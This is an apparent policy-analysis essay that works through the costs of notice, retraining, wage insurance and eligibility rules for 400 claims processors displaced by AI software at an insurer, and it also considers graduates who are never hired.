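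Addison and Portugal (1992) offers a more hopeful figure for white-collar workers, finding that longer written notice may more than double the share who move directly to a new job. If 80 of the 400 would have done so anyway, at least 80 more would now join them. But most of that notice was voluntary, so the figure may be too high. *Advance Notice and Postdisplacement Joblessness* (Ruhm 1992) found that lengthy notice only slightly raised the chance of avoiding time out of work and did not shorten the average spell. The range of 16 to 28 is safer for planning.

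The insurer might prefer to pay everyone an extra month's salary and send them home. That would cost $2 million, about twice the wages for the 203 worker-months the processors would actually stay, and the insurer would get no work in return. The Swedish estimates imply the money would add 600 person-months out of work, while the earlier research by Card, Chetty and Weber implies only about 65. Some workers, such as those with a job lined up, would reasonably choose the money anyway. The plan could make notice the default and let individuals trade it for severance.

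### How long training has to pay off

Before paying for courses, the planner could offer all 400 people one-on-one help with their job search. In the federal trial, this help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person over the follow-up period. At those rates, the group would earn an extra $1.3 million to $2.8 million.

Suppose 100 of the processors still need a new occupation and enroll in a two-year course. Their skills will probably lose value over time, so assume that the yearly gain in earnings starts at $12,000 and falls in a straight line to zero over *T* years. The average gain is then $6,000 a year:

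Total gain = ½ × $12,000 × *T* = $6,000 × *T*

If the course costs $20,000 and the worker gives up $10,000 in earnings, the gains must total $30,000 for the course to break even. That takes five years, or about five and a half with 5 percent interest. The gains begin after the course ends, so for someone who enrolls at 45, they need to last until about age 52.

In Hyman's estimates for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), approved workers gave up about $10,800, close to the assumed $10,000. His figures for training range from about $6,200 to $10,000 a year, so $20,000 for two years is at the top of the range. The starting gain of $12,000 looks too high, since workers' yearly gains began at $6,350 and peaked at $9,259. But the gains lasted longer than five years and totaled $58,700, nearly what a straight-line decline from $12,000 to zero over ten years would add up to.

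The results change little in Hyman's wider sample, which adds people with weaker work histories. Workers in that sample gave up about $6,800 and later gained about $54,400.

These averages include approved workers who never trained, which is a more serious problem. If half of the approved workers trained and approval did nothing for the rest, each trainee would have lost about $21,600 in earnings, or 80 percent of a year's pay. Their first yearly gain would have been about $12,700, close to the assumed $12,000. But the assumed $10,000 in lost earnings would be far too low, since 80 percent of a $60,000 salary is $48,000.

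Earnings gains may also be smaller for office workers. Under the main federal training law, trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about 13 percent, or $7,800 a year on earnings of $60,000.

| Illustration | Lost earnings | Course cost | First yearly gain | Years the gains must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | 5.0 |
| Cheaper course | $10,000 | $12,400 | $12,000 | 3.7 |
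| Half of Hyman's workers trained | $21,600 | $20,000 | $12,000 | 6.9 |
| Same, at office pay | $48,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | 11.3 |
| Gain of 13 percent | $10,000 | $20,000 | $7,800 | 7.7 |
| Gain of 13 percent, at office pay | $48,000 | $20,000 | $7,800 | 17.4 |

Under the least favorable assumptions, a 50-year-old would retire before the course paid off. Judging by the table, planners should worry more about lost earnings than about fees. If the processors could study part-time without losing any pay, the $20,000 course would break even in 3.3 years. They could start during the notice period, so the extra month would also give them time to train.

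A course can also benefit the worker but cost the public more than the worker gains. If the gains last only three years, they total $18,000. A trainee who gives up $10,000 and pays no fees comes out $8,000 ahead, but the public has spent $20,000, so the trainee and the public together lose $12,000. High enrollment is therefore weak evidence that a course is worth its cost.

### A wage insurance cap set for factory pay

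TAA's wage insurance paid half of the drop in a worker's pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, and only in new jobs that paid $50,000 or less. Those limits suited most of the factory workers who used the program. They would work differently for the insurer's staff:

| Illustration | Old pay | New pay | Loss over two years | Payment | Share of loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operator | $40,000 | $32,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | 50% |
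| Claims processor | $60,000 | $42,000 | $36,000 | $10,000 | 28% |
| Claims supervisor | $85,000 | $55,000 | $60,000 | $0 | 0% |

The processor reaches the subsidy's maximum after about 13 months. Until then, the subsidy raises income from the $42,000 job to $51,000 a year, which is still a strong reason to accept it, so the cap mainly reduces the protection afterward.

Because of the earnings limit, a $50,000 job is worth as much to the supervisor over two years as a $55,000 job. The first pays $100,000 plus the maximum subsidy of $10,000, and the second pays $110,000 with no subsidy. Once the subsidy ends, the $50,000 job pays $5,000 a year less. A subsidy that shrank gradually as the new salary rose would avoid this two-year tie.

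The planner could also tie the cap to the worker's old salary. The $10,000 maximum is a quarter of the machine operator's old pay. A quarter of the processor's would be $15,000, enough to cover 42 percent of the loss. If 200 processors took $42,000 jobs, the higher cap would raise the cost from $2 million to $3 million. It would protect their incomes better, but we don't know whether it would also get them back to work sooner, because the evidence comes from people around 50 who had earned less.

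### Help for everyone, or only for AI layoffs

Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official writing for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, asks whether governments should tie help to the cause of a layoff. President Nixon raised the same question in 1973, when he proposed phasing out TAA and making unemployment benefits more generous for all workers. Leibenluft favors a strong basic program for every displaced worker, with extra help for people who suffer unusual harm from AI. He says it would be perverse to give someone who lost a well-paid job to AI much more help than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

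The main objection to helping everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, is cost. Suppose 2,000 people in the insurer's region lose their jobs in a year, 400 of them because of AI, and help costs $10,000 per participant. A program for AI layoffs might approve two thirds of the affected workers, roughly TAA's approval rate for petitions in the mid-2000s. If half of those approved took part, the program would reach 133 people and cost $1.3 million. A program open to everyone, with the same participation rate, would reach 1,000 people and cost $10 million.

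The extra $8.7 million would help only 67 more people displaced by AI. It would also reach 800 people who lost their jobs for other reasons, so the case for spending it depends mainly on whether they need help too. Many of them probably do, because they face the same job market as the people displaced by AI.

In 2019, The Century Foundation, a think tank, instead proposed extending TAA to job losses from technology and major changes in government policy. The Department of Labor would keep a list of occupations affected by automation, and workers could apply individually or as a group with details of their own layoff. They could draw at least 52 weeks of extended benefits without having to train, and another 52 weeks to finish a course.

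A list of eligible occupations would be faster than investigating each employer, but choosing the occupations is hard. The Century Foundation compared McKinsey's automation scores with the 34 occupations that had shrunk fastest. A cutoff of 70 percent, which the foundation did not propose, would have included only 15 of them, which accounted for less than a third of the jobs lost. It would have left out executive secretaries, an occupation that scored 54 percent and lost about 240,000 jobs, and computer programmers, an occupation that scored 38 percent and lost about 52,000. Automation did not cause all of these losses, but the example shows that a list could easily miss people who need help.

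The TAA for Automation Act of 2019 would have made workers displaced by automation eligible for existing services. *Making the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Work for the New Economy* (Curnin, Heintze and Johnson, 2021), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed changing the training as well. Its new Trade and Technology Adjustment Assistance program would have central administration, a training platform and "rainy day" funds for temporary support. Central administration might reduce delays, but the evaluations support one-on-one help and employer-linked courses more than they support a general training platform.

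Leibenluft's idea of presumptive eligibility would suit the insurer's 400 processors better than a TAA petition. Workers in high-risk occupations would qualify automatically, with little paperwork, and could get help before they were laid off. The Century Foundation would also require employers to give the state a list of the workers they lay off. Caseworkers could use that list to enroll the processors during their notice period.

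The planner could offer job search help and wage insurance to everyone who is laid off, and reserve long, expensive courses for people whose occupation has few openings. Officials would then use job vacancies, which they can measure, to decide who gets the courses, and would not have to determine whether AI caused a particular layoff.

In this illustration, the extra month of notice costs about $1 million in wages, courses for 100 people cost $2 million, and wage insurance for 200 people costs $2 million under the existing cap. The total is $5 million, while the insurer saves $24 million a year in wages, before paying for the software. Leibenluft suggests a fund that grows with displacement, perhaps financed by taxes on those who profit most from AI. A tax on AI layoffs alone would bring back the dispute over whether AI caused a layoff. Unemployment insurance taxes could avoid that dispute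 because they already rise with an employer's layoffs, whatever the reason.

### The graduate the insurer never hires

Before the insurer bought the software, it lost about 15 percent of its processors each year and hired 60 people to replace them, many of them recent graduates. Now it hires none, so after five years 300 people will have missed out on these jobs, most of them without ever knowing it.

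The plan offers almost nothing to people who have not had a job, because notice, severance and wage insurance all depend on having had one. A program for displaced workers would exclude them even if it covered every cause of job loss.

Parts of the plan could even make their search harder. Leibenluft suggests helping firms move workers into new roles instead of laying them off. If the insurer moves 60 processors into positions it would otherwise have filled from outside, it hires 60 fewer outsiders. Wage insurance could have a similar effect, because an experienced processor who takes a $42,000 job can receive $51,000 in the first year, while a graduate in the same job gets $42,000.

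Helping these graduates would take a separate budget for first jobs. The Century Foundation proposed letting states turn TAA benefits into grants to employers or wage supplements for apprentices. A state could offer similar support to people who have never had a steady job. At $10,000 each, 60 apprenticeships a year would cost $600,000. The benefit would depend on how many of those apprenticeships employers would have offered without the money.
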